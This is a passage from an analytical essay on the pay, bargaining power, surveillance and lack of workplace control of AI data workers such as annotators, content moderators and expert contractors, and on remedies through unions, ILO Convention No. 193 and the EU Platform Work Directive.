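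The table compares hourly pay for data work from several sources. Outsource Accelerator, a trade website, reports on a 2025 survey of 752 workers on 15 platforms, including Mechanical Turk, Scale AI and Appen. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives rates recruiters advertised in October 2026.

| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Short online tasks in Egypt, 2024 | $1.22 on average | Raymond and colleagues |
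| Labelling violent and sexual text in Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 after tax | *Time* |
| Online tasks in 94 countries, 2025 | $2.15 on average, counting unpaid time | Outsource Accelerator |
| Checking social media posts in Brazil for Appen | $3.50 | Dias |
| Rating and other data work in the United States, 2025 | $15 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Software engineers, 2026 | up to $120 advertised | PYMNTS |
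| Specialists in condensed matter physics, 2026 | $170 advertised | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights lawyers, 2026 | up to $400 advertised | PYMNTS |

Skill explains most of the difference between the bottom rows and the rest, but it doesn't explain why an American rater earns about four times as much as a Brazilian checking posts. The Brazilians had to judge 40 posts an hour on subjects such as politics and floods, which is at least as hard as rating search results. Dias writes that in many cases the Brazilians did not get paid at all.

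Earnings also depend on how many hours of work are available, as well as the advertised rate. A lawyer who gets $400 an hour for six hours and then has no work for the rest of the month earns $2,400 that month, about what an American rater makes in four 40-hour weeks at $15 an hour.

### Do experts have bargaining power?

A data worker can earn $400 an hour without having much bargaining power. In the bargaining formula, the wage depends on the worker's outside option as well as her share of the gain, so a good outside option is enough to explain a high rate. The median American lawyer earned about $73 an hour as an employee in 2024, but experienced lawyers in private practice can charge clients several hundred dollars an hour. A lawyer who can bill $350 an hour has no reason to write rubrics for $100.

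Suppose an hour of her work is worth $600 to the developer. At $400, she gains $50 over her usual rate and the developer gains $200. Her share of the total gain is 0.2, the same as the badly paid annotator's in the earlier example. She earns 70 times as much because her work is worth more and she has clients. Her actual share may be larger, but no outsider can tell without knowing what the work is worth to the developer.

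Her scarcity does give her some power. If only a few hundred lawyers know the field well enough, a developer that wants good training data on it can't replace her as easily as Sama could replace a labeller. The higher elasticity for expert projects on PeoplePerHour is consistent with this. But for most experts, a vendor sets the rate for a whole project and can withdraw it. Katya's first project at Mercor was paused after two days.

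A clearer test is whether contractors can resist a pay cut. In November 2025, press reports citing contractors said Mercor had ended a project called Musen, on which several thousand people had been earning about $21 an hour for work for Meta, and invited them to join a similar one called Nova at $16, almost a quarter less. The contractors' accounts leave it unclear whether Meta or Mercor wanted the lower rate. The work was general rather than expert, so the case shows how little power generalists had, but not what would happen to the lawyers.

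Experts also have less bargaining power because a developer can reuse a good rubric without paying its author again. The lawyer's first hundred questions on civil rights law may be worth a great deal, but the next hundred may be worth less if the model has learned from the first. She can keep her rate only if developers keep wanting harder questions than the ones they already have.

PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, and that "data annotator" ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. These figures show strong demand for people in 2026, but not that it will last in any particular field.

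### When models do the labelling

Language models have been able to do some annotators' work since at least 2023. That year, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers classify tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by the author's position on an issue. They measured accuracy as agreement with trained research assistants, and ChatGPT's was about 25 percentage points higher on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of what a worker's label cost.

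Models can also replace people who compare answers. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that people liked summaries from a model trained on another model's preferences about as much as summaries from a model trained on human preferences. Developers now commonly use models to grade answers against rubrics written by experts, so one rubric writer replaces many raters.

Some workers have automated their own tasks. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. Dias found that Brazilian workers with about 90 seconds to check each post used ChatGPT for help. A buyer that learns this has a reason to use the model directly instead of paying the worker.

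Vendors and developers have already moved away from general annotators. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 of them and said it would increase its team of specialists tenfold. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* reports that technology companies are relying less on human moderators and labellers as software improves, and that contracts are getting shorter and vendors' margins are shrinking. The number of Kenyan jobs lost to automation is harder to estimate, because Sama's redundancies followed a scandal and the loss of one client, and work has also moved to cheaper countries.

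Automation weakens annotators' bargaining position before it removes any jobs. A developer that can get usable labels from a model for a few cents an hour has a much better alternative to hiring an annotator, so it will pay her at most the value of what she does better than the model. If she catches the one error in fifty that the model makes, she may still be worth hiring, but for fewer hours. An annotator whose labels are no better than the model's has no bargaining power.

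The same process is less advanced for experts. A lawyer's rate depends on how much better she is than the model at the questions the developer cares about, and she is paid to narrow that difference. If she has a practice to return to, $400 an hour is good pay for this work, but the deal is worse if her clients will later use the model too.

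## Is lack of control a separate wrong from low pay?

Expert contractors are the best test of whether lack of control is a separate wrong from low pay. If a civil rights lawyer who earns $400 an hour and has a practice to return to still has a serious complaint about lack of control, then raising annotators' pay would not solve the whole problem.

### Five workers compared

The table compares five kinds of worker on their pay and alternatives, and on how much say they have over their work. The last kind belongs to an imaginary firm that thirty translators own together.

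| Worker | Pay and alternatives | Say over the work |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced moderator in Nairobi | About $230 a month, with few other employers wanting the same skills | Almost none: managers set shifts, duties and targets |
| Microtask worker in Cairo | About $1.22 an hour, often on top of another job | Chooses tasks and hours, but not prices or instructions |
| Expert contractor in the United States | Tens to hundreds of dollars an hour, which can stop at any time; some have a practice, others have lost their careers | Can turn down projects, but has no part in the rules, the deadlines or the monitoring |
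| Salaried engineer at a developer | Often several hundred thousand dollars a year, with other companies hiring | Wide choice of methods and some influence, but no vote on company policy |
| Member of a worker-owned firm | Whatever clients will pay, which may be modest | One vote on managers, rules and the division of income |

The moderator does badly on both pay and control, but the two do not always go together. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports that Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, paid one Kenyan moderator 30,000 shillings a month for at least 45 hours a week. That is about $1.18 an hour before bonuses, nearly the same as the average Egyptian microworker earned. The microworker can skip a task he dislikes or close his laptop, while the moderator has to watch the next clip in a shift that someone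 else assigned, but the moderator's income is much steadier.

### One Mercor contractor's account

Katya, the former content marketer who could not afford to turn down Mercor's offers, also told Josh Dzieza how the company hired her. A computer-generated voice called Melvin interviewed her on camera and asked sensible questions about her CV. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer.

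Katya signed at once and joined a chat channel where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote requests for a chatbot, model answers and rubrics, and one task took several hours. Managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or why. She still said it was "like having a real job".

Mercor cancelled the project within days, and Katya described her position as "No warning, no security, nothing". On her second project she judged conversations between chatbots and their users. Managers would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone rushed to do as many as they could before the tasks ran out. Katya answered notifications at dinner and in the toilet. Her third project was much like the first, except that her requests now had to make the model fail. Mercor allowed the same time for the harder task and paid her $8 an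 hour less.

In the end she applied for a job in a coffee shop. She expected the minimum wage, but she would know her hours each week and have colleagues to talk to. Then she got a notification on her phone that one of her Mercor projects had resumed.

Most of this fits the dependence view. On the first project Katya did not know who the client was and had monitoring software on her computer, but she was happy until the work stopped. At the coffee shop she would have had a boss and no vote in how it was run. She cared about more than money, though, since she was ready to give up a good hourly rate for steady hours and other people around her. A company that can end someone's work at any moment without giving reasons also has the kind of power that modern republican philosophers call domination. Two weeks' paid notice would have helped with both complaints.

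Mercor's customers cause some of this instability. Dzieza explains that a developer may buy a batch of chemistry data, test its effect on the model, then ask for something different or go to another vendor, so vendors often get little notice themselves. Mercor says it gives workers "as much notice as possible", according to an essay by the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, extracted in Longreads (2026). Between February and April 2026, companies hired and fired Fowler on seven projects across four platforms.

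Other contractors complained more directly about orders. Chris, who used to draft episodes of a reality television show, said that contractors who asked for guidance could get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment". He could lose the job if he judged badly. Lawyers, designers and scientists told Dzieza that managers just out of university gave them contradictory instructions and threatened to remove them for working slowly. A raise would not make those managers more competent or let the contractors overrule them.

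But Chris had no other income, and several of the others badly needed the money too. Mercor's spokesperson said that many complaints came from people who had taken project work but expected a full-time job. Dzieza mentions a playwright who was making $10,000 a month, but doesn't say whether he resented the rules. A contractor with a thriving career who objects to having no say would settle the question, but hardly any appear in the reporting. The closest may be a reporter who worked on Meta's models and told the Reuters Institute, in *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, that humans were "the fuel behind the whole thing". That sounds like Chomsky's "ancillary tools", though it may be a description rather than a complaint.

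### Management by software

Software directs much of data work and checks the results. Many platforms mix in tasks with known answers so that software can score each worker's accuracy. A worker whose score falls too low stops getting tasks.

Workers often have no way to find out why they lost a job. On Data Annotation Tech, a platform run by the vendor Surge AI, people learn that they have lost the job when they log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". One man in Texas, who taught voice models to respond with suitable feeling, found that the support button no longer worked. He never learned whether he had worked too much, worked badly or done nothing wrong.

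Mercor timed Chris to the second with a program called Insightful and could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. If Chris stopped typing for a few minutes, the program asked him whether he had been working. He started switching it off while he read instructions, to seem faster. When he passed the target time, he switched it off and finished the task without pay. The monitoring therefore also cut his real hourly pay, and a higher official rate would have compensated him for part of the harm.

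Vendors have a reasonable defence of monitoring, because they sell verified human work and pay many contractors by the hour for work that nobody sees. Some contractors cheat. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) describes people who were removed from projects for using AI, under rules that banned even the writing aid Grammarly. Pressure from the vendor explains some of the cheating. Dzieza met a retail expert who turned off Insightful and asked chatbots for help after her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

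A worker-owned vendor would also have to check timesheets and catch cheats, but its members could decide which checks to use, see their own scores and remove a manager who set impossible targets. On the control view, these powers are what matter, and workers can have them even under quite strict monitoring.

### The complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. They concern the platform Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026).

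The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing while people worked. The Dutch complaint says that on 22 May 2026 a worker's computer connected to trackers associated with seven services, including LinkedIn and Google, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris collective that studies digital labour, found that they could turn the recorded data into a video of a whole work session. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays this finding from Reuters and adds that workers had to send identity documents and videos of their faces to a company called Persona. The complaints say that Outlier repeated these checks without explanation. Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI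 trainers* (2026) reports that noyb also alleges that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran during the work.

The next day, Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and that workers consent to them. It said the tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure correct pay. A spokesperson added that a separate tool records time and screen activity on some projects, and that contributors choose to use it and switch it on themselves. Popular AI (2026) noted in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that no regulator had established any wrongdoing by early November.

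Scale AI's reasons are plausible for identity checks and timers, but harder to apply to an advertising tracker, which has no obvious role in preventing fraud or protecting a client's secrets.

How much the workers' consent counts depends on whether they could refuse without serious hardship. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually give their employers free consent, because an employee may fear the consequences of refusing. Outlier's workers are legally freelancers, but the same worry applies to the unemployed language specialist who called the work desperate. It applies much less to John, who could leave. Workers accept surveillance partly because they need the job, so better alternatives would give them some protection against being monitored.

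The complaints could also fully succeed without giving anyone a say in the work. Outlier might have to remove trackers and tell people what data it holds about them, but still set tasks and rates as before. noyb's request that regulators examine how the platform assigns tasks comes closer to the issue of control.

### What moderators' contracts allow

Moderators in outsourcing offices usually have contracts, but some employers never gave them a copy. Tighanimine and Pidoux worked with five members of the African Content Moderators Union to obtain the documents. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and it can protect workers outside Europe if the organisation operates there. Teleperformance, for example, has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama has an office in the Netherlands.

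Between November 2024 and March 2025, five former workers in Kenya and Nigeria asked Teleperformance and Sama for their personal data. Teleperformance made workers use an online form that did not let them reply, and sent one of them a broken link. Sama was more forthcoming, although it first left out a page of one worker's confidentiality agreement. Four of the five eventually received a contract or a letter of appointment.

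Teleperformance's documents called one moderator, who was told when hired that the job was translation, a "Swahili customer representative". Teleperformance managers could require extra hours, and could change "functions and duties" at their discretion. Sama's contracts required employees to give the job their full attention during business hours and whenever else the company found it necessary, without extra pay. Sama could also move people to another workplace, even outside Kenya. It renewed one moderator's contract twice for a year, then for one week.

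In Herbert Simon's model, employees agree in advance to a range of tasks, but these contracts barely state that range. A moderator who objects that she never agreed to watch killings cannot rely on a list of duties, because the managers could change it.

Documents from five workers cannot show how common such terms are, and the participants belonged to a union in dispute with these companies. But the contracts are good evidence of what managers were entitled to do, because the companies wrote them. On the republican account, even unused power counts as domination, so this is the evidence that matters. A more awkward problem is that millions of office workers have contracts that let the employer assign "other duties as required", though few of those contracts cover a job that can cause post-traumatic stress.

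Some of the terms also affected pay. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of monthly salary for reaching targets that the contracts did not specify. One Sama worker received a performance rating of zero and a raise of 1,400 shillings (about $11) a month. Tighanimine and colleagues also found that Sama's confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and company operations, and lasted for five years after people left. Sama could ask a court to stop anyone who broke them.

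A moderator who obeys such an agreement cannot compare conditions with others. Matthew McMullen, a data-industry executive, told Dzieza that secrecy also weakens expert contractors, who "can't demand what they're worth" because they cannot prove what they have done. Here lack of control causes low pay, so unions may need to win workers the right to speak about their work before they can win a raise.

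### Whose judgement goes into a label

Employers tell most workers what to do. In data work, the client may also tell workers how to interpret what they see, because the client is buying their judgement. An annotator might have to sort texts into three groups, "Sexually Explicit", "Suggestive" and "Non-Sexual". If she thinks a poem fits none of them, she still has to choose one.

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied how clients' judgements end up in data labels. The philosopher Michel Foucault used *dispositif* for a network of rules, habits and objects through which people exercise power. Between 2019 and 2021 they collected 210 instruction documents from an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires and three platforms that Venezuelans used. They interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight people who buy data work. They also signed up to the platforms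 and did some of the tasks.

They found that clients' instructions set the categories in advance, often without explaining them. Some documents warned workers that the client could ban them or withhold payment for inaccurate answers, and the client decided what counted as accurate. Workers learned to ask themselves what the client wanted to see. Some had to use Google Translate to read the instructions, and workers wrote guides for one another in Spanish.

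A buyer can reasonably want consistent labels. A self-driving car company, for example, cannot let each annotator decide whether a scooter is a bicycle. Nobody thinks a tailor is unfree because he cuts a coat to the customer's measurements. If the thirty translators in the table did annotation work, their clients would send them instructions too, so self-management would not end imposed categories.

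The translators, however, could tell the client that a category made no sense, agree among themselves how to treat doubtful cases, or turn the project down. An annotator on a platform who acts on the same objection may lose pay for answers marked wrong. People who hold the control view can accept that the client chooses the product and still object that the worker has no way to challenge a bad instruction.

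Miceli and Posada attribute much of the workers' obedience to poverty. The workers they met depended on the income and had few other options, so they avoided questioning instructions. This supports the dependence view at least as much as the control view. An expert contractor with savings risks much less by disputing a rubric, and a sensible client would want her to, though she has no right to an answer.

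### Contractors are already self-employed

Lincoln thought that working for oneself cured the evils of lifelong hired labour. Most platform and expert contractors are already legally self-employed. A Mercor advertisement on Jobs.ca, *Media Specialist and News Analyst*, promises contractors "full control over their work schedule and methods". If that is true, the control view gives no reason to object to their situation.

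The promise is hard to reconcile with Insightful, target times and managers who demand attendance at video meetings. By March 2026, workers had brought three class actions against Mercor within six months, alleging that it wrongly classed them as contractors while exercising "extraordinary control" over them. According to one suit, a man accepted a project, then discovered that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts and risked losing his account if he stopped.

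A Mercor contractor is self-employed for tax purposes, but she is not independent in Lincoln's sense and cannot build a business. Although she owns her laptop, she does not own the queue of tasks, deal with the client or keep what she writes. If she is bound to secrecy, she also cannot show her past work to win the next customer, as a freelance designer can.

American courts often decide whether someone is really a contractor by asking how far the company directs the work. California's test for most occupations requires the company to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. Workers who win such a case become employees, with rights such as a minimum wage and overtime pay, but they gain no share in decisions, and the company may then direct them openly. On the dependence view, this is a clear success, but on Ellerman's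 version of the control view, the court has addressed the wrong problem.

Some contractors do meet Lincoln's standard. The lawyer with her own practice is independent for most of the week and follows Mercor's rules for four hours on a Tuesday evening. Under Ellerman's argument, even those four hours are wrong, but the lawyer can give them up and remain independent.

### Choosing one's hours

Many data workers say they value choosing when to work, a kind of control that most employees lack. A parent who labels images during a child's nap may have more say over her day than a member of a cooperative who has to work the hours the majority sets.

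Research on call-centre jobs suggests that people value control over their schedules mostly when the alternative is unpredictable hours. In a 2017 study, the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered job applicants different combinations of pay and conditions. Most would give up little or no pay to set their own schedule within normal hours. But the average applicant would give up 20 per cent of their pay to avoid a schedule that the employer set at a week's notice, and 8 per cent to work from home.

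Expert contractors often have unpredictable hours anyway. Chris compared his months at Mercor to waiting for a starting gun at any hour of the day. Almost Social (2026) quotes a Slack exchange from Dzieza's report in which one worker asked how long the evening's tasks would last and another wanted to know "whether I can sleep or not". A contractor in that position can choose her hours, but she earns money only if she works when tasks are available.

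Mas and Pallais estimate how much control is worth to workers in pay, which suggests a deeper objection. If an applicant would accept an unpredictable schedule for enough extra money, then lack of control may be one more unpleasant feature of a job, like noise or a long commute. On this view, an employer who pays workers enough extra to accept it does them no separate wrong.

The damage may be larger than workers realise when they accept the money. A 1997 study of thousands of British civil servants, who had secure jobs, found that those with persistently little control over their work were nearly twice as likely to develop heart disease. A 2012 analysis of almost 200,000 Europeans found a smaller effect, with about 23 per cent more heart disease among people whose jobs combined high demands and low control. This is evidence that control matters to people's lives apart from poverty, but it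 does not refute the objection, because employers could in principle pay for damage to health too.

People who see lack of control as a separate wrong can reply that someone's willingness to sell a thing does not show that the sale is acceptable. Some voters would sell their votes for $50, but nearly every democracy forbids it, even though buyer and seller would both gain. This reply assumes that a say at work is more like a vote than like a benefit such as a quiet office, so it will persuade only people who accept Anderson's comparison of workplaces with governments.

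### If engineers count too

In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens on work computers, because its models needed examples of how people use computers. When an employee asked about refusing, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop. *The Verge* reported the exchange, and Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) repeats it. The same month, Meta said it would cut about a tenth of its workforce.

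These employees had become data workers without changing jobs, and the recording closely resembled what noyb alleges about Outlier. More than 1,800 of them signed a petition. In June an internal leak exposed some of the collected data (Landymore, 2026, *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up*). Meta then paused the programme, according to International Business Times UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026).

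The petition is the best evidence so far that people object to having no say at work even when pay is not the problem. Many of Meta's staff earn several times the national average and could find other work. The evidence is still imperfect, because only two or three per cent of the workforce signed, and some may have feared that Meta was training their replacements just before dismissing them. Others may have cared about privacy rather than who runs the company.

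If the petitioners had a complaint on the control view, so do most employees in the world. An accountant, a bus driver and a well-paid engineer all work under rules they did not make. Critics conclude that the control view cannot explain what is wrong with data work in particular, and that a theory is mistaken if it implies that an engineer with a fortune in shares is a wage slave.

Some people who hold this view accept that it applies widely. The Knights of Labor never meant to single out one trade, and Ellerman's argument applies to every employment contract. A practice can be wrong even when it is very common. Until the second half of the nineteenth century, a married woman in England generally could not own the money she earned, and the law was not justified by the number of women it affected. This answers the objection that the view covers too many people, but it is not a reason to start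 with annotators.

The republican version can give a reason, because it allows for degrees of control. Meta's engineers know what they are building, choose many of their own methods, and can organise a petition that newspapers report. Meta may have paused more because of the leak than the petition, but the employees could at least make their case together. When Mercor replaced the Musen project with Nova at a lower pay rate, thousands of contractors joined a new Slack workspace with only two channels. Mercor had removed the support rooms and stopped workers from messaging one another directly. Its moderators also deleted complaints from its Reddit forum.

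Part of that difference comes from money. Companies listen to engineers because replacing them is expensive, and engineers speak up because they can afford to lose the job. To that extent, the republican version overlaps with the dependence view.

Low pay and lack of control overlap only partly, though, because they have different remedies. Mercor could have kept the channels open, explained the change and let contractors appeal against removal without raising hourly pay. It could also have raised the rate to $30 and still left them unable to ask why a project had ended.

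## What each view would change: unions, law and worker ownership

People who hold the dependence view want data workers to have unions, or enough money to turn down bad work. People who hold the control view want workers to elect representatives or own the business. Many defenders of free exchange expect such measures to put some workers out of work.

Giving people cash is the simplest remedy for dependence on an employer. In a randomised trial in rural Kenya that began in 2018, the charity GiveDirectly promised adults in some villages about 75 US cents a day for twelve years. Economists reported in 2023 that recipients worked about as much as before, but did less of it for wages and more for themselves. The dependence view predicts this, because the money made it easier to do without an employer. A graduate in Nairobi would need far more than 75 cents a day to turn down annotation work,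 and nobody is offering that much. Data workers have mostly turned to unions and the law instead.

### Organising in Kenya and across borders

Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame for an AI data company in Kenya. He then started a second job, writing intimate messages to strangers in personas the software assigned him. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026 it held one of its largest events, at the Nairobi Arboretum, to sign up new members.

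DAIR, a research institute that supported the association's launch, calls it an advocacy group. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), a series of interviews that includes one with the association's founding president, Joan Kinyua, describes its work similarly. No vendor is known to have signed a collective agreement with the association.

Such an agreement would be hard to win. In Kenya an employer has to recognise a union that represents a simple majority of eligible staff. If vendors hire people on contracts of less than six months, a union that signs up half an office in March may lose most of those members by September. Platform contractors have no common workplace in which to form a majority. Even a recognised union would bargain with a vendor whose client could leave, as Meta left Sama.

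Organisers have therefore looked for allies abroad. On the Data Workers' Inquiry website, where data workers write about their own conditions, the association's founders say a works council in Essen, Germany, gave them strategic advice. The AI for Social Impact newsletter *Deep Dive* reports that content moderators from nine countries formed a global trade union alliance in 2025. It also describes a January 2026 strike at the Dublin offices of Covalen, a vendor whose staff help train Meta's AI. The strikers wanted union recognition, higher pay and better leave.

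The newest of these groups is Data Workers United, which held its first event online in late November 2026. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that more than a hundred people took part. One woman asked how to organise where data workers have no community yet and confidentiality clauses often forbid them to discuss their work. A Venezuelan who had organised before advised her to start by talking to others and collecting information. Over the next two years the group plans to offer training, connect workers and support them in disputes, and it hopes to hold a global congress in autumn 2027.

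Data Workers United gets its money from a philanthropic fund in the network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. A grant can pay for training and a congress, but a strike usually needs a fund that the strikers' own organisation controls, like the one that paid for lodging in Lowell in 1836. For now the group can raise workers' bargaining power mainly by giving them information, which is useful because they often do not know who the client is or what others earn.

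### The dispute over Google's raters

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, began hiring "super raters" in 2023 to grade and rewrite the answers of Google's AI products. According to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), generalist raters started at $16 an hour, while super raters, who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work. Workers GlobalLogic hired through staffing agencies earned about two thirds of what their colleagues did.

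On 21 January 2025, Ricardo Levario, a super rater, joined other union members in sending all 1,800 raters a survey about pay and conditions. They used GlobalLogic's social channels, which the company had long encouraged its remote staff to use. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the channels during working hours. A manager told a staff meeting that raters could still chat about films, food and pets, but that money and benefits were not appropriate subjects. Levario complained to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied to him on a Monday morning, and Levario had lost his job by one o'clock that day.

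The Alphabet Workers Union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, that GlobalLogic had illegally stopped raters from discussing their pay (Fortune, 2025). But President Trump had dismissed a member of the board in January 2025, which left it with too few members to decide cases for most of the year.

Google said the raters were Hitachi's employees and Hitachi was responsible for their conditions. The board had ruled in January that Google was a joint employer of a different group of contractors, which would have obliged it to bargain with them, but a court nullified that ruling in April. The union's organiser, Shannon Wait, estimated that Google used between seven and ten AI contractors. Raters at each contractor would probably have to negotiate separately, and Google could cancel its contract with any vendor that agreed to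 pay more.

Union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal, according to Fraizer. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that the union had about 60 members in early 2024. Even if it still had 60 when Levario lost his job, tripling would have brought it to 180, or at most about one rater in eight, which is too few to win a vote or strike effectively.

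Allwork.Space's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Fired as Company Clamps Down on Organizing* (2025) reports that more than 200 contractors lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs in August 2025. Many of the workers blamed their protests over pay. The timing of Levario's dismissal is good evidence of retaliation, but the case is weaker for the mass layoffs, because GlobalLogic had already cut hundreds of jobs early that year and may have needed fewer raters. Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, a summary of a *Wired* investigation, reports that internal documents show efforts to automate rating with data the raters had produced.

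In their demand letter of April 2025, the raters asked for fairer pay and job security, which are demands about bargaining power. Researchers at Google DeepMind in London, who build the same company's AI and would be expensive to replace, are asking for control over their work. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the 1,200 London staff will soon vote on a union whose organisers want the right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that automates killing.

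### What a works council can decide

Dachwitz writes that Data Workers United takes inspiration from the works councils at TikTok in Germany and at Majorel and Telus, two outsourcing companies. A works council is a committee that employees elect to represent them to their employer. In Germany, staff can elect one at any workplace with at least five permanent employees, even if none of them belongs to a union.

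A German employer needs its works council's agreement before it introduces software that can monitor how people behave or perform, and before it changes when shifts begin and end. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. An outsourcing office with a works council could not install a program like Mercor's Insightful unless the council or the committee accepted it. The council could insist, for example, that pauses to read instructions count as work.

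These powers address part of the control view's objection, and they do not depend on workers being scarce or well paid. But unions, rather than councils, usually negotiate wage levels, the employer chooses its clients and products, and self-employed contractors cannot vote in council elections. A council also cannot veto the closure of a department. In 2025 TikTok decided to close a Berlin team of about 150 content moderators and give their work to software and outside contractors. Staff went on strike that July with the service workers' union ver.di, but they bargained mainly over severance pay and notice.

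### Convention No. 193

The ILO adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Australia, Indonesia, Mexico and Spain were among the countries in favour. The United States and New Zealand voted against, and the United Kingdom abstained. The treaty covers online work such as data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi driving and delivery.

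The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request. Outlier and Remotasks would clearly qualify. An office where human managers assign the videos might not qualify, but its staff would still have ordinary employment rights.

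Some of the treaty's protections cover every platform worker, including the self-employed. These workers have the right to form unions and bargain collectively, to be paid in full and on time, to see and correct their personal data, and to withdraw from work that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in serious and imminent danger. Valerio De Stefano, a Canadian labour law professor, thinks this last right could protect an online worker who stops looking at harmful content. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) interprets the treaty article by article. De Stefano helped the workers' side during the negotiations and tends to choose the interpretation that favours workers.

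The treaty guarantees the minimum wage only to employees. Governments merely have to consider whether to extend it to the self-employed, and most data-work platforms treat their workers as self-employed. Governments must therefore also make sure that platforms classify people correctly, based mainly on how they work and get paid rather than on the label in the contract. A contractor who cannot set her price, find her own clients or choose her methods would have a good claim to be an employee.

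Under Article 15, a worker who asks is entitled to a written explanation of any significant automated decision that harms her working arrangements or access to work. She can also ask for a review, but only of automated decisions to refuse payment, suspend her account or dismiss her. The man in Texas who logged in to Data Annotation Tech one day and found no tasks would have been entitled to know why, if the United States had ratified the treaty and the decision was automated.

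Governments must also ensure "appropriate human involvement" in these explanations and reviews. De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must examine the facts and be able to reverse the decision, because software that checks its own work with the same data would only reach the same result. His reading is sensible, but the phrase is vague. He notes that the spokespersons for employers and workers settled this article behind closed doors, so courts will find little in the record to help them interpret it.

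The treaty also covers intermediaries, the businesses that stand between a platform and its workers. A country that permits them must decide which duties fall on the platform and which on the intermediary, so that neither can blame the other. This would help annotators who work for a platform's subcontractor. But a developer that only orders labels from a platform is a client under the treaty's definitions, and appears to have no duties. On that reading, the treaty would have placed no duties on OpenAI, the richer company, in its dealings with Sama.

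Governments can also weaken the treaty by excluding "limited categories" of platforms or workers, at least for a time, after consulting unions and employers. The law of the place where someone works should "preferably" govern her contract, which leaves room for a platform to choose another country's law. The ILO had planned to adopt a recommendation with detailed guidance, but negotiators ran out of time.

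A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and none appears to have done so by early December 2026. *Mauritius*, by the building workers' federation BWI, describes a campaign for ratification and reports that union leaders in the country met the labour minister on 7 September. Ratifying an ILO convention often takes years, since governments usually change their own laws first.

### The European directive

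European Union law goes further, although few governments have put it into effect. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions expect some other governments to use the occasion to weaken existing protections.

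Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, explain the three main reforms:

1. If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise.
2. The platform must tell workers how its software judges them, and only a human being may decide to suspend or dismiss them.
3. The platform must consult workers' representatives before it changes these systems, and must give workers a private channel in which to talk and organise.

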